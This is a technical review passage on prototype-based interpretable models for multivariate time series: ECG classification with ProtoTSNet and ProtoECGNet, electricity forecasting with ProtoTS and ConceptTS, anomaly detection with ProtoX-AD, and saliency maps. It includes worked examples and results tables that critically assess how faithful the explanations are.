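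One test of the design used artificial data with four channels. Three channels each contained one of four patterns, and their combination determined the class, which gives 4³ = 64 classes. The fourth channel was irrelevant. The network classified every test series correctly, and its prototypes matched the planted patterns. Each second-level prototype picked out one pattern in each useful channel and gave low, even values to the irrelevant channel.

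On real data, the network classified wrist movements recorded along three axes as running, walking, sawing or imitated epileptic seizures, with 94% accuracy and a standard deviation of four percentage points. The second-level prototype for seizures contained two different patterns on the first axis, one of which also appeared in the prototype for sawing. This suggests that the first axis is a poor guide for distinguishing seizures from sawing, though it may be useful for other classes.

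The number of prototypes grows exponentially with the number of channels only if every combination of patterns means something different. The review *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) presents this growth as a general problem and gives the 64 prototypes of the artificial test as its example. But those data had 64 classes, and Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl chose one second-level prototype per class. For the wrist data they needed only four second-level prototypes, plus six single-channel prototypes for each axis. Even without exponential growth, twelve leads with six prototypes each would give 72 single-channel prototypes, and every second-level prototype would be a list of 72 numbers.

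The design has two other weaknesses. To show a second-level prototype, Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl draw the best-matching real series for each channel. These series may come from different recordings, so the reader may see a combination that no single recording contains. Separate encoders also make it hard to use differences in timing between channels, such as a wave reaching one lead slightly before another, because each encoder summarises its whole series before the model combines the channels.

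### Channel importance in ProtoTSNet

In ProtoTSNet, Małkus and colleagues keep the channels partly separate and match segments instead of whole series. The encoder consists of small encoders called groups, usually 32 of them. A random mask selects which channels each group receives and replaces the rest with zeros. The designer sets the share of channels each group keeps. With ten channels and a share of 0.5, for example, each group receives five channels, and the set of five differs between groups.

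Each group applies its own convolutions and produces a single number per time step. The groups do not exchange information at this stage, so noise in one channel can affect only the groups that receive that channel. A mixing layer then computes each of the 32 latent features as a weighted sum of the groups' outputs at the same time step. The prototypes are segments of these latent features. ProtoTSNet compares each prototype with every segment of the input, using ProtoPNet's log-ratio, and keeps the best match.

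The mixing weights show how much the network relies on each group, and the masks show which channels each group received. Małkus and colleagues combine the two into an importance score for channel m:

Iₘ = Σⱼ |Σᵢ δᵢₘ wᵢⱼ|

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from group i to latent feature j, and δᵢₘ is 1 if group i receives channel m and 0 if it does not. Suppose there are three channels, A, B and C, three groups that receive AB, AC and BC, and only one latent feature:

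| Weights from groups AB, AC and BC | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the network relies mostly on the group with A and B, and the formula correctly gives C a low score. The second row could come from a network that uses only A. B and C still get half of A's score because they share groups with it, and the formula doesn't account for channels that a group's convolutions ignore. In the third row, A is the only useful channel but gets the lowest score, because its two weights cancel out even though the two groups may compute quite different things from it.

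With 32 groups and many latent features, such accidents should be less extreme. But Małkus and colleagues warn that the scores become too high when each group keeps a large share of the channels. A small share separates the channels better but may hide relationships between them. They suggest starting with a large share and reducing it until accuracy begins to fall.

The score is also global, so each channel has one score for the whole model, regardless of the prototype or input. A ProtoTSNet prototype covers all channels, so a cardiologist looking at two matched segments of a twelve-lead ECG would learn which leads the model tends to use, but not which leads made those segments similar. Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl's second-level prototypes come closer to showing this because they differ between classes.

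### Training and the synthetic test

Before training any prototypes, Małkus and colleagues train the encoder for 50 epochs (passes through the data) to reconstruct its inputs with a decoder, which they then discard. The main training has four stages. The first trains only the prototypes and the mixing layer, so that the prototypes adapt to the encoder. The other three follow ProtoPNet: joint training, projection and refitting of the last layer. Małkus and colleagues describe all four stages as a repeating cycle, but their algorithm runs the first stage only once and then repeats the other three. In the experiments they ran four rounds, about 360 epochs in total. The loss has no diversity term, but it includes a penalty on the mixing weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful groups towards zero.

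The encoder's early training was important. Małkus and colleagues compared four versions of ProtoTSNet on 30 datasets, with and without groups and with and without reconstruction. The full version, with both, had the best average rank, 1.90, and the version with groups but no reconstruction had the worst, 3.03. On the wrist movements that Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl also used, the full version reached 96.8% and the version without reconstruction reached 87.7%. But across all 30 datasets, the full version averaged 69.7% and the version with neither averaged 69.1%. The groups are therefore useful mainly for the channel scores.

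To check ProtoTSNet's explanations, Małkus and colleagues made a dataset in which they knew which channels and time steps mattered. It had four classes and three channels, two of them relevant. The classes differed only in the first 40 of 100 time steps, and the rest was random. ProtoTSNet classified all 100 test series correctly with one prototype per class, and the irrelevant channel got a low score.

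Every prototype covered part of the important stretch, but some also covered irrelevant steps, and the prototype for class 3 included many of them. Małkus and colleagues explain that a partial overlap is enough to recognise the class, so nothing in training moves the prototype further. With a real ECG, a cardiologist would have no record of which steps were important. The plot would mark the whole segment in one colour, and the cardiologist might look for meaning in a part that contributed nothing.

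### ProtoTSNet on 30 datasets

The UEA archive is a standard collection of 30 multivariate datasets, with 2 to 1,345 channels and 8 to 17,984 time steps. Małkus and colleagues ran ProtoTSNet and seven other methods on it and ranked the methods on each dataset:

| Method | Kind of explanation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | None | 2.73 |
| LITEMVTime | Post-hoc | 3.03 |
| ProtoTSNet | Built-in | 3.90 |
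| TapNet | None | 4.33 |
| Shapelets | Built-in | 4.43 |
| PETSC | Built-in | 5.30 |
| MTEX-CNN | Post-hoc | 5.73 |
| XCM | Post-hoc | 6.00 |

ProtoTSNet had the best rank of the three methods with built-in explanations, but this result depends on how the ranking treats unfinished runs. When a method needed too much time or memory, Małkus and colleagues gave it the lowest rank for that dataset. The shapelet method failed on five datasets. On the 25 it finished, it was more accurate than ProtoTSNet on 13, less accurate on 11 and equal on one. ProtoTSNet therefore leads because it could handle all the datasets, which is a real advantage, and not because it was more accurate. The shapelet method also passes its distances to a large set of decision trees, which makes its built-in explanation hard to follow.

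ROCKET, which uses random convolutional filters, was the most accurate method overall, even though it failed on four datasets. On the other 26, it averaged 72.4%, against 66.8% for ProtoTSNet. More than half of this difference comes from two datasets. ROCKET scored 90.8% on worm movements, where ProtoTSNet scored 38.9%, and 59.5% on handwriting, where ProtoTSNet scored 20.2%. Without these two datasets, the difference falls to about 2.3 points. In the statistical test Małkus and colleagues used, with eight methods and 30 datasets, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 1.9 to be significantly different. ROCKET and ProtoTSNet differ by less than that, but the test is too weak to show that they are equally accurate.

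The prototype lengths behind these scores also affect what the explanations can show. Małkus and colleagues chose the length for each dataset by cross-validation, and on ten of the 30 datasets the best prototypes were as long as the whole series. A match with such a prototype does not show where in the series the important pattern lies, so on these datasets ProtoTSNet lost the advantage of comparing segments.

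### Negative evidence and the closest prototype

Małkus and colleagues looked more closely at Libras, a dataset of hand movements from Brazilian sign language. It has 15 classes and two channels, the horizontal and vertical position of the hand. When they reduced the number of prototypes from ten per class to two, so that people could look at all of them, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.3%.

Like ProtoPNet, ProtoTSNet starts with negative weights between each prototype and the other classes, and a penalty in the last stage of training shrinks them. Negative evidence is harder to use than a plain resemblance, because the reader has to judge what is missing from a trace. On Libras, a stronger penalty made the explanations simpler but lowered accuracy:

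| Strength of the penalty | Negative weights left | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Many | 88.3 |
| 0.003 | A few | 85.6 |
| 0.01 | Almost none | 85.2 |

The test set has 180 gestures, so the strongest penalty reduced the number of correct answers by five or six. Removing negative weights should not by itself lower accuracy, because softmax can give the same probabilities without them. But the network would then need positive weights from prototypes to other classes, and the strongest penalty left almost no connections between a prototype and any class but its own. That simpler structure probably explains the lower accuracy.

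Małkus and colleagues also measured how often the prototype most similar to a test gesture belonged to the gesture's true class. The median over the 15 classes was about 90%. The figure was 100% for three classes, but 40% for class 7 and only 8% for class 2. Each class had 12 test gestures, so 8% is about one gesture.

The top match is therefore usually a good guide to the class, but it is nearly always wrong for class 2. Małkus and colleagues do not give the accuracy for class 2 on its own. The network may mislabel most of these gestures, in which case the wrong match at least shows the reader what it confused them with. Or it may label many of them correctly by adding up several weaker matches, and the reader would then see a correct label next to a prototype of a different class.

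The network sometimes labels a gesture correctly even though the closest prototype belongs to another class. At the same setting, it labelled 85.6% of gestures correctly, while the closest prototype came from the true class for 81%, averaged over all classes, so this happened for at least 4% of gestures. As with SCNpro, the prototypes' contributions summarize the calculation better than their similarities do.

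A second prototype for a class does not always add information. For some classes, the two prototypes covered different movements or different parts of one movement. For others, they covered essentially the same part of the same training example. A diversity term might have prevented this overlap.

### ProtoECGNet: three branches for 71 diagnoses

Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, took on several labels and many channels together. They used PTB-XL, a public database of 21,799 ten-second ECGs with twelve leads, from 18,869 patients. Each recording has one or more of 71 labels. A cardiologist and an internist sorted the labels by the kind of looking that each requires, and each group got its own network, or branch:

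| Branch | Labels | What a prototype covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | The whole recording |
| Waveform shape | 52 | About 0.94 seconds |
| Diffuse patterns | 3 | The whole recording |

The missed beats from the earlier example belong to the rhythm branch, which can take in several beats at once. Early ventricular beats belong to the shape branch. The diffuse patterns are the effects of the drug digitalis, disturbances of the body's salts, and a normal ECG. A doctor can only recognise a normal ECG by checking everything. Sethi and colleagues admit that this sorting is a simplification, because some conditions show up in both rhythm and shape. An early ventricular beat, for example, is both early and misshapen.

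The rhythm branch uses one-dimensional convolutions along time. The other two branches treat the ECG as an image with 12 rows and 1,000 columns. Their first filter spans all 12 rows, so they can respond to differences between leads. All three branches use a scaled cosine similarity. The shape branch slides its prototypes along the recording and averages the five best matches.

Sethi and colleagues also adapted the training terms to several labels. The clustering term pulls a recording towards a prototype of any diagnosis that the patient has, and the separation term pushes it away only from prototypes of diagnoses that the patient does not have. A new contrastive term then arranges the prototypes themselves:

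Contrastive = −(1/√P) × (average similarity of prototypes whose diagnoses occur together − average similarity of prototypes whose diagnoses do not)

P is the number of prototypes. For each pair of prototypes, C is the number of training recordings with both prototypes' diagnoses divided by the number with at least one of them. The pair has weight C in the first average and 1 − C in the second.

Suppose one pair of diagnoses has C = 0.5 and another pair never occurs together, so C = 0. If the prototypes of the first pair have a similarity of 0.8 and those of the second pair 0.1, the averages are 0.80 and 0.33, and the term lowers the loss. If the similarities are swapped, the averages are 0.10 and 0.57, and the term raises the loss.

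Drawing together the prototypes of diagnoses that occur together makes sense when the diagnoses share a visible sign, as different kinds of heart attack do. But the term may also build one hospital system's habits into the model. If two diagnoses occur together in the training data for reasons unrelated to the trace, the term still draws their prototypes together, and a patient with only one of them may look similar to both.

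After training and projection, Sethi and colleagues freeze the branches and train a fusion layer, which computes all 71 diagnoses from the similarity scores of all three branches. A rhythm diagnosis can therefore use prototypes of waveform shape. This helps with conditions that fit more than one branch, but it makes the explanation longer.

Even with this structure, ProtoECGNet does not show which lead mattered. In one example, the shape branch matched 0.9 seconds of a patient's ECG to a training case of heart attack, and Sethi and colleagues write that the model "appears to have identified a match" from the leads over the front of the heart. The similarity score covers all twelve leads, so this is their own reading of the plot. For the rhythm branch, they highlight lead II to help the viewer, although the network receives every lead.

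The highlighted time window is also shorter than the part of the signal that can influence the match. The shape branch uses a standard ResNet-18 encoder, in which one latent vector can depend on 435 time steps. A prototype covers three neighbouring vectors, so a match can depend on up to 499 steps, or about five seconds, although the plot highlights only 0.94 seconds.

### Results on PTB-XL

Sethi and colleagues measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen recording with a diagnosis than to a randomly chosen recording without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Macro-AUROC is the unweighted average of the AUROCs for the 71 diagnoses, and weighted AUROC gives common diagnoses more influence.

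| Model, trained on all 71 labels | Macro-AUROC | Weighted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional black box | 0.9250 | 0.9081 |
| Two-dimensional black box | 0.8990 | 0.8932 |
| One-dimensional prototypes | 0.8977 | 0.8857 |
| Two-dimensional prototypes, whole recording | 0.9074 | 0.8916 |
| Two-dimensional prototypes, segments | 0.9091 | 0.8743 |
| Three branches with fusion layer | 0.9132 | 0.9066 |

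The fused model performs almost as well as the best black box. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the contrastive models outperformed the black boxes, but the published version says that they matched them. For weighted AUROC, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.9000 to 0.9128 for the fused model and 0.9012 to 0.9147 for the black box. Sethi and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of comparable performance, which is reasonable for common diagnoses. The gap is larger in macro-AUROC, which suggests that prototypes do worse on rare diagnoses. However, a few of these diagnoses have only one positive case in the test set, so their figures are very uncertain.

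The comparison favours the prototypes in one respect, because it sets three networks with a trained fusion layer against a single black box. Sethi and colleagues did not train a fusion layer for black-box branches. They cite an ensemble of black boxes from an earlier study, which is a closer counterpart to the fused model. That ensemble reached 0.929, which is 0.016 higher than the fused model.

Adding the contrastive term raised the fused model's macro-AUROC from 0.8855 to 0.9132 and improved every other prototype model as well, but some of the improvement may come from the way the weights were chosen. Sethi and colleagues ran a 1,000-trial search to choose the weights of all four prototype terms for the contrastive models. For the models without the contrastive term, they took the weights from an earlier study of brain waves.

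### What the two physicians rated

A cardiologist and an internist rated every prototype in the final model from 1 to 5 on how well it represented its diagnosis and on how clean and readable its signal was. Both found the signals mostly clean and readable, with average ratings of 4.48 from the cardiologist and 4.73 from the internist. They differed noticeably on how well the prototypes represented their diagnoses, with averages of 4.29 from the cardiologist and 3.59 from the internist.

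The scores leave out the prototypes that the physicians judged to have the wrong label. This is reasonable if the aim is to rate the clarity of the traces, but a mislabeled prototype is one of the worst faults such a model can have, because it supports the wrong diagnosis every time it matches. Scores for ordinary training recordings would also help as a comparison. Projection guarantees that each prototype is a real ECG with the right label in the database, and a random ECG with that label might score nearly as well.

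The physicians saw no new patients and no predictions. Nobody asked them whether a patient's ECG resembled the prototype the model had matched it to, whether the highlighted seconds contained the reason for the diagnosis, or whether the explanation would have changed their own decision. Song and colleagues, who include some of ProtoECGNet's designers, later asked their seven medical students about resemblance. The students found 67.9% of the matches convincing for a model much like one of ProtoECGNet's branches, and 82.9% for the model whose prototypes came from unlabelled data. Both models had classified all of these cases correctly, and convincing matches are most likely in such cases.

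### The cost in accuracy

ROCKET and ProtoTSNet differ in almost every part, so comparing them cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes. Part of the large gap on the worm data comes from ProtoTSNet's grouped encoder and reconstruction stage. When Małkus and colleagues used a plain encoder and skipped the reconstruction stage, ProtoTSNet's accuracy on that data rose from 38.9% to 57.7%.

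Comparisons that keep the encoder the same are more informative, and their results are mixed. On PTB-XL, prototypes lowered the macro-AUROC of the one-dimensional network by 0.027 but raised that of the two-dimensional network by 0.008. Song and colleagues trained the same encoder on unlabelled ECGs with and without a prototype layer, then fitted a simple classifier to each. The version with prototypes did worse on four of six datasets, mostly by a modest amount. After further training on labelled data, their prototype model reached 0.911 on PTB-XL, about the same as ProtoECGNet's fused model.

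Built-in explanation thus seems to lower accuracy by somewhere between nothing and a few percentage points, depending on the encoder and the data. The loss also depends on how simple the explanation has to be. On Libras, cutting the prototypes to two per class and removing almost all the negative weights lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 85.2%. On a dataset of structural heart disease, Song and colleagues used 83 prototypes per diagnosis instead of 14, and their model matched the version without prototypes once it had at least 8,000 training examples.

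That dataset has 12 diagnoses, so the larger model contains 996 prototypes. On PTB-XL, which has 71 diagnoses, 14 prototypes for each make 994. A doctor can look at the few prototypes that contributed most to one patient's diagnosis, but is unlikely to study a thousand ECGs to learn what the model relies on in general.

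## Prototypes in forecasting and anomaly detection

In a classifier, each prototype adds to the score of one or more classes. A forecasting model has to produce a whole curve, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, so each prototype must contribute a value at every future time step. One solution is to give each prototype a vector, which the network compares with the encoded input, and a typical future curve. The forecast is the average of these curves, weighted by similarity.

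Suppose a network has one prototype for workdays and one for holidays, and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for tomorrow:

| Demand | 4 a.m. | Noon | 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday curve | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| Holiday curve | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Forecast | 50 | 81 | 86 |

At noon, for example, the forecast is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81. The forecast peaks in the evening, although the prototype with the larger weight peaks at noon. A grid operator who looked only at the closest match would wrongly expect the peak at noon. The two curves and their weights fully determine the forecast, but they don't show how the encoder arrived at the weights.

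Averaging has two drawbacks. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 because the network cannot determine whether tomorrow is a holiday, the forecast is a mixture that fits neither kind of day. And because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the forecast always lies between the lowest and highest curves, so no weights could produce a demand of 95 at noon.

### How ProtoTS makes a forecast

Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoTS*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, built a forecaster of this kind. To their knowledge, it is the first model whose prototypes each carry a sequence of outputs. It works as follows:

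1. The input contains the recent values of the target, such as electricity load, and other variables such as temperature and holidays. For the period to be forecast, the model also receives calendar data and weather forecasts.
2. A separate small encoder turns each variable into a vector at every time step, and the model adds these vectors together.
3. A bottleneck squeezes the result into far fewer numbers and expands it again, which is meant to remove irrelevant information.
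4. A weighted sum over the time steps gives a single vector z, the denoised representation.
5. The model measures the distance d from z to each prototype's vector μᵢ and computes a weight, wᵢ = exp(−d(z, μᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(z, μⱼ)).
6. The forecast is Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is prototype i's curve.

"Denoised" describes the purpose of the bottleneck. During training, the bottleneck learns to drop whatever doesn't help the forecast, but a reader cannot see what it dropped. It does improve accuracy. On electricity load, removing it raised the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome, from 0.106 to 0.143.

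The weights reflect only how close the input is to each prototype relative to the others. Distances of 1.00 and 1.85 give weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and so do distances of 11.00 and 11.85. So a day unlike anything in the training data can get the same weights as an ordinary workday. ProSeNet's similarities for such a day would all be close to zero.

ProtoTS learns its prototype curves together with the rest of the model and does not project them onto real days, so a curve labelled "summer" is not the record of any summer day. People chose the label after looking at the curve and at the days on which the prototype had a large weight.

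### Splitting and editing the prototypes

Adding prototypes makes the forecasts less crude but eventually makes the curves hard to tell apart. Peng and colleagues therefore arrange the prototypes in a tree. They train 6 to 12 root prototypes first, then split some or all of them into two or three children each. The program assigns each training example's error to the prototypes most similar to that example, then splits the prototypes with the highest average error.

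The children split their parent's weight. If the holiday prototype has a weight of 0.3 and its children have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, their curves enter the forecast with weights of 0.24 and 0.06. A person can look at the roots for an overview and the children for detail. But the tree improves accuracy only slightly. The average error was 0.106 with the tree and 0.110 with a flat set of prototypes, and the results varied by about 0.003 between runs.

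An expert can change the model by splitting a prototype, adding a root or redrawing a curve. For example, Peng and colleagues split one region's prototype for the Spring Festival (Chinese New Year) in two because they knew that demand changes during the festival. The original prototype was a child of the holiday root, and the region's other five roots corresponded to workdays, non-working days, winter, mild weather and summer. One of the new prototypes stayed active throughout the festival. The other started on the first day of the lunar year and grew stronger each day, with lower daytime demand and a higher evening peak as people stayed at home.

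The split lowered the mean squared error on festival days from 0.099 to 0.090, averaged over five runs. This is a useful improvement on rare days that matter to a grid operator, and an expert could tell which prototype to split because the curves were readable. But a split also adds parameters to the model. Peng and colleagues do not compare it with splitting a prototype chosen at random, so some of the gain might have come without any expertise. They also give no results for redrawing a curve by hand, which would test more directly whether experts can put their knowledge into the model.

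### ProtoTS's accuracy and user study

The main tests used two datasets, LOF and EPF. LOF, which Peng and colleagues released with the model, contains three years of simulated electricity load for four regions at 15-minute intervals, along with 22 other variables. The models predicted one day of load from the previous four days. EPF contains hourly electricity prices from four European markets and one American market, and the models predicted one day of prices from the previous week.

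| Model | Average error on LOF | Average error on EPF |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTS | 0.106 | 0.218 |
| TiDE | 0.134 | 0.324 |
| iTransformer | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| TimeXer | 0.157 | 0.238 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.189 | 0.389 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.213 | 0.302 |

ProtoTS had the lowest mean absolute error in every region and market. On LOF, nearly all of its lead over TiDE came from two of the four regions. Electricity load is the most favourable test for ProtoTS because demand follows a daily pattern. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that irregular series need more prototypes, which makes the model harder to interpret. On exchange rates, ProtoTS did worse than DLinear, a simple linear model, with a mean squared error of 0.380 compared with 0.354.

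Peng and colleagues also showed 24 people forecasts with explanations from ProtoTS and two other interpretable models. The participants had to work out from each explanation the season of the input and whether the day was a weekend, a public holiday or part of the Spring Festival. They answered 77% of the questions correctly with ProtoTS, 64% with the Temporal Fusion Transformer and 62% with N-BEATSx. ProtoTS scored 73 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and the other two models scored 30 and 39.

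These differences are large, but the questions suit ProtoTS, whose prototypes correspond to seasons and holidays. Three of the four questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would get nearly half of all the answers right. Nobody answered the questions from the forecast alone, even though a curve with a high midday peak may suggest summer. The study also did not ask participants to judge whether a forecast was likely to be wrong, which a grid operator would want to know.

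### An extra factor in the forecast

*ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) describes ProtoTS's calculation differently. In its account, a separate network computes a number, bᵢ, from the encoder's output to multiply each prototype's contribution. The forecast is then Σᵢ wᵢbᵢpᵢ, so the similarities and curves alone no longer determine it.

In the earlier example, suppose this network produces 1.2 for the workday prototype and 0.5 for the holiday prototype:

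| Demand | 4 a.m. | Noon | 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from weights and curves | 50 | 81 | 86 |
| Forecast with the extra factors | 49.5 | 84.6 | 82.2 |

The peak moves from evening to noon, although the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and both curves are unchanged. An operator who saw only the weights and curves would get the wrong explanation.

The formulas that Peng and colleagues published contain no such factor for the roots or the children. Jiang and colleagues write its name like a program variable, value_bias, so they presumably found it in the source code, which is public according to the abstract of *ProtoTS*. The criticism applies to the tested model's results only if that model included the factor, in which case the paper leaves out part of the calculation.

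Jiang and colleagues also trained the model with 12 root prototypes. The same prototype had the highest weight on practically every test segment, but the average weights were all close to 1/12. Since the highest of 12 weights that add up to 1 cannot be less than 1/12, the weights must have been almost equal on nearly every segment. They therefore carried hardly any information about the input, and the differences between forecasts had to come from the extra factors. ProtoTS has a penalty that favours concentrating the weight on a few prototypes, but its default setting had little effect, and a stronger setting made the forecasts noticeably less accurate.

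With nearly equal weights, the model mixes 12 standard curves in proportions set by a black box instead of reasoning from similar cases. This seriously weakens the explanation, even though a program could still display each product wᵢbᵢ and the curves multiplied by these products would add up exactly to the forecast.

The problem may not arise on all data. Peng and colleagues plot weights that change with the seasons, weekends and holidays, and these changes would be less clear if the weights were nearly equal. Jiang and colleagues, who were developing a rival model, do not measure how much accuracy the ProtoTS model they trained loses when every factor is set to 1. That test would show directly how much of a forecast the similarities and curves explain.

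### Named concepts instead of curves

ConceptTS replaces prototypes with concepts, named yes-or-no statements such as "the wind is calm in this block". Jiang and colleagues argue that one curve per prototype is too restrictive when many variables interact. A "summer night" prototype would need versions for rain, rush hour and extreme heat, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Twenty concepts allow about a million combinations.

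A large language model proposes the concepts and writes a short program for each one to label the training data. ConceptTS learns to estimate the probability that each concept applies to the past, to short blocks of the forecast period and to the whole period. A decoder turns these probabilities into a forecast. An expert can change a probability and see how the forecast changes. For instance, raising the probability of "calm" from 0 to 1 raised the forecast of air pollution, as expected, because still air lets particles build up.

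However, ConceptTS has a bypass of its own. A narrow residual channel carries information from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the concepts, and a penalty controls how much the model relies on it. Jiang and colleagues tested several penalties on fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) at a site in Beijing, then switched the channel off to see what the concepts could do alone:

| Penalty on the bypass | Error with the bypass (µg/m³) | Error with concepts only (µg/m³) |
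|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The model's main reported error at this site is 12.71, close to the 12.34 of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. But at that setting the concepts alone give a much higher error, so they explain only part of the forecast. With the strongest penalty, they explain almost all of it, but the error is 24% higher than XGBoost's. ConceptTS is therefore open to much the same objection as ProtoTS, though its designers disclose the bypass and measure its effect.

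These errors are also low because every model in the comparison received the true future weather and the true future levels of five other pollutants. One of these, PM10, includes PM2.5 particles. Without information about the future, ConceptTS had an error of 55.59 at the same site, slightly worse than the best model's 54.78.

Jiang and colleagues then replaced all the concept probabilities with the opposite of the correct labels, and the error rose from 15.4 to 99.7. They take this as evidence that the decoder relies on the concepts, which it does, but they had disabled the bypass for this test, so the decoder had little else to rely on. Giving it the correct labels also increased the error, to 23.3. They explain that intermediate probabilities represent degrees, such as "slightly cold". If so, a probability of 0.6 for "cold" describes how cold it is rather than the model's confidence, and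 a reader could easily misunderstand it.

On one region of the LOF data, ConceptTS did worse than all seven models it was compared with, with an error of 0.350 against 0.153 for LightGBM. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to a shift between the training and test data, and partly to their concepts, which describe short-term conditions and cannot express daily or yearly cycles. Prototypes with whole curves suit series that have such cycles.

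Prototypes can also guide a forecast without storing curves. *Interpretable Prototype-Conditioned Adaptation for Weather Forecasting* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtoCast, in which each prototype selects a correction to the network's internal features at one place on the map. ProtoCast scored best on 13 of 16 measures on global weather data. A reader can separate the prototypes' contributions to each correction, but later layers mix the corrected features across variables and locations. As a result, the contributions don't add up to the forecast, unlike the curves in ProtoTS's published formula.

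### Prototypes of normal and abnormal patterns

An anomaly detector looks for events such as leaks or faults, usually without labelled examples of them. ProtoAD, described by Li, Jentsch and Müller (2023) in *Prototypes as Explanation for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, learns prototypes of normal behaviour and compares a new sequence with them to calculate an anomaly score. The prototypes show an engineer what normal behaviour looks like, but not what kind of anomaly has occurred. The training data must also contain no anomalies, which *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* notes is hard to guarantee outside benchmarks.

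Sánchez-Ferrera, Wetzer and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoX-AD*, also train on normal data, but they create artificial anomalies from it. For water leaks, the method works like this:

1. Take a normal record of night-time water flow and make three altered copies, multiplied by 1.4 to 1.7, 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.6 to 2.9, to imitate leaks of increasing size.
2. Train a prototype classifier to recognise which alteration, if any, each record has undergone. Each alteration has three prototypes, and so does "unaltered".
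3. Give the classifier a new record and calculate the anomaly score, −log p, where p is the probability of "unaltered".
4. Find the prototype nearest to the record in latent space, and use a decoder to draw it.

The score is close to 0 for a typical normal record and 2.30 when p is 0.10. If the nearest prototype belongs to the largest multiplication, the engineer learns that the record is unusual and that it looks like a large leak.

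However, the nearest prototype does not fully explain the score. ProtoX-AD defines similarity as the negative squared distance and combines the similarities for all the prototypes in a linear layer. A prototype that matches perfectly has a similarity of zero and adds nothing to the sum, as in the network that separated handwritten zeros from other digits.

Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues tested the method on artificial curves with bumps, on yearly temperature records from two sources, and on water flow in Yorkshire. They measured detection by AUROC, here in per cent:

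| Data | ProtoX-AD | Similar network without prototypes | Isolation forest | ProtoX-AD with learned alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curves | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.5 | 83.0 |
| Temperature, GISTEMP | 99.6 | 99.5 | 89.2 | 83.9 |
| Temperature, gcag | 91.5 | 97.5 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Water flow, 90th percentile | 98.8 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 47.9 |

Using prototypes lowered performance by six percentage points on one temperature source but not on the other datasets. However, an isolation forest, a standard method that needs no neural network, did equally well on water flow.

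The last column shows how much the method depends on choosing the right alterations. When a network learned them without information about what the anomalies would look like, detection on water flow was no better than guessing, and the prototypes did not resemble meaningful anomalies. The hand-made alterations closely follow the definitions of the anomalies. A temperature record counts as abnormal if its yearly average is more than 0.25 degrees from the baseline, and the alterations shift that average outside this range. Averaging the 12 monthly values should be enough to identify almost every abnormal year. These tests therefore give little evidence of how well the method detects anomalies that nobody expected.

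Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues assessed the explanations by measuring the distance between each test series and the prototype drawn for it. On the water data in the table, the average error was 0.35, compared with 0.44 for KMEx, which shows a real or altered training record instead of a decoded curve. This measure favors smooth curves because they do not contain another record's noise. It also does not show whether the prototype represents the right kind of anomaly. Plots of a few artificial curves suggest that it often does, but the researchers do not count how often, even though the dataset records whether each bump points up or down.

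## What saliency maps and surrogate models explain instead

A hospital that already uses an accurate heartbeat classifier can get explanations by applying a post-hoc method to it, without replacing it with a prototype network. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi et al., 2023) groups these methods by how they work: some trace the output back through the network, some change the input and observe the effect on the output, and some fit a simpler model that imitates the network.

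### Gradients and activation maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢₜ, where S is the network's output for a class and xᵢₜ is the measurement in channel i at time step t. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if that one measurement rose slightly.

A small change can give the wrong impression. Suppose the output for "early" equals the height of one point in the trace up to a height of 1, and stays at 1 above that. If the point has a height of 2, a slight change makes no difference and the gradient is 0, although the output would fall to 0 without the point. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline X̄, often a series of zeros, to the real input X:

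IGᵢₜ = (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢₜ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(X̄ + α(X − X̄))/∂xᵢₜ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Its average is 0.5, so the point gets a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The values for all the points add up to the difference between the model's output for the trace and its output for the baseline.

A class activation map requires a convolutional network that averages the outputs of its last set of filters over time before the final layer. If Aₖ(t) is the output of filter k at time t and wₖ is that filter's weight for the class, the map is Σₖ wₖAₖ(t). The map's average over time is the class's score before softmax, apart from a constant. The map is nearly a built-in explanation, because the network adds up these numbers to compute the score. But each number depends on a whole receptive field, as with a segment prototype, and the map includes no example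 to show what pattern the filters responded to. Delaney and colleagues drew such maps for ECG200, a small set of heartbeats, and found that the beginning of the trace mattered most for both classes.

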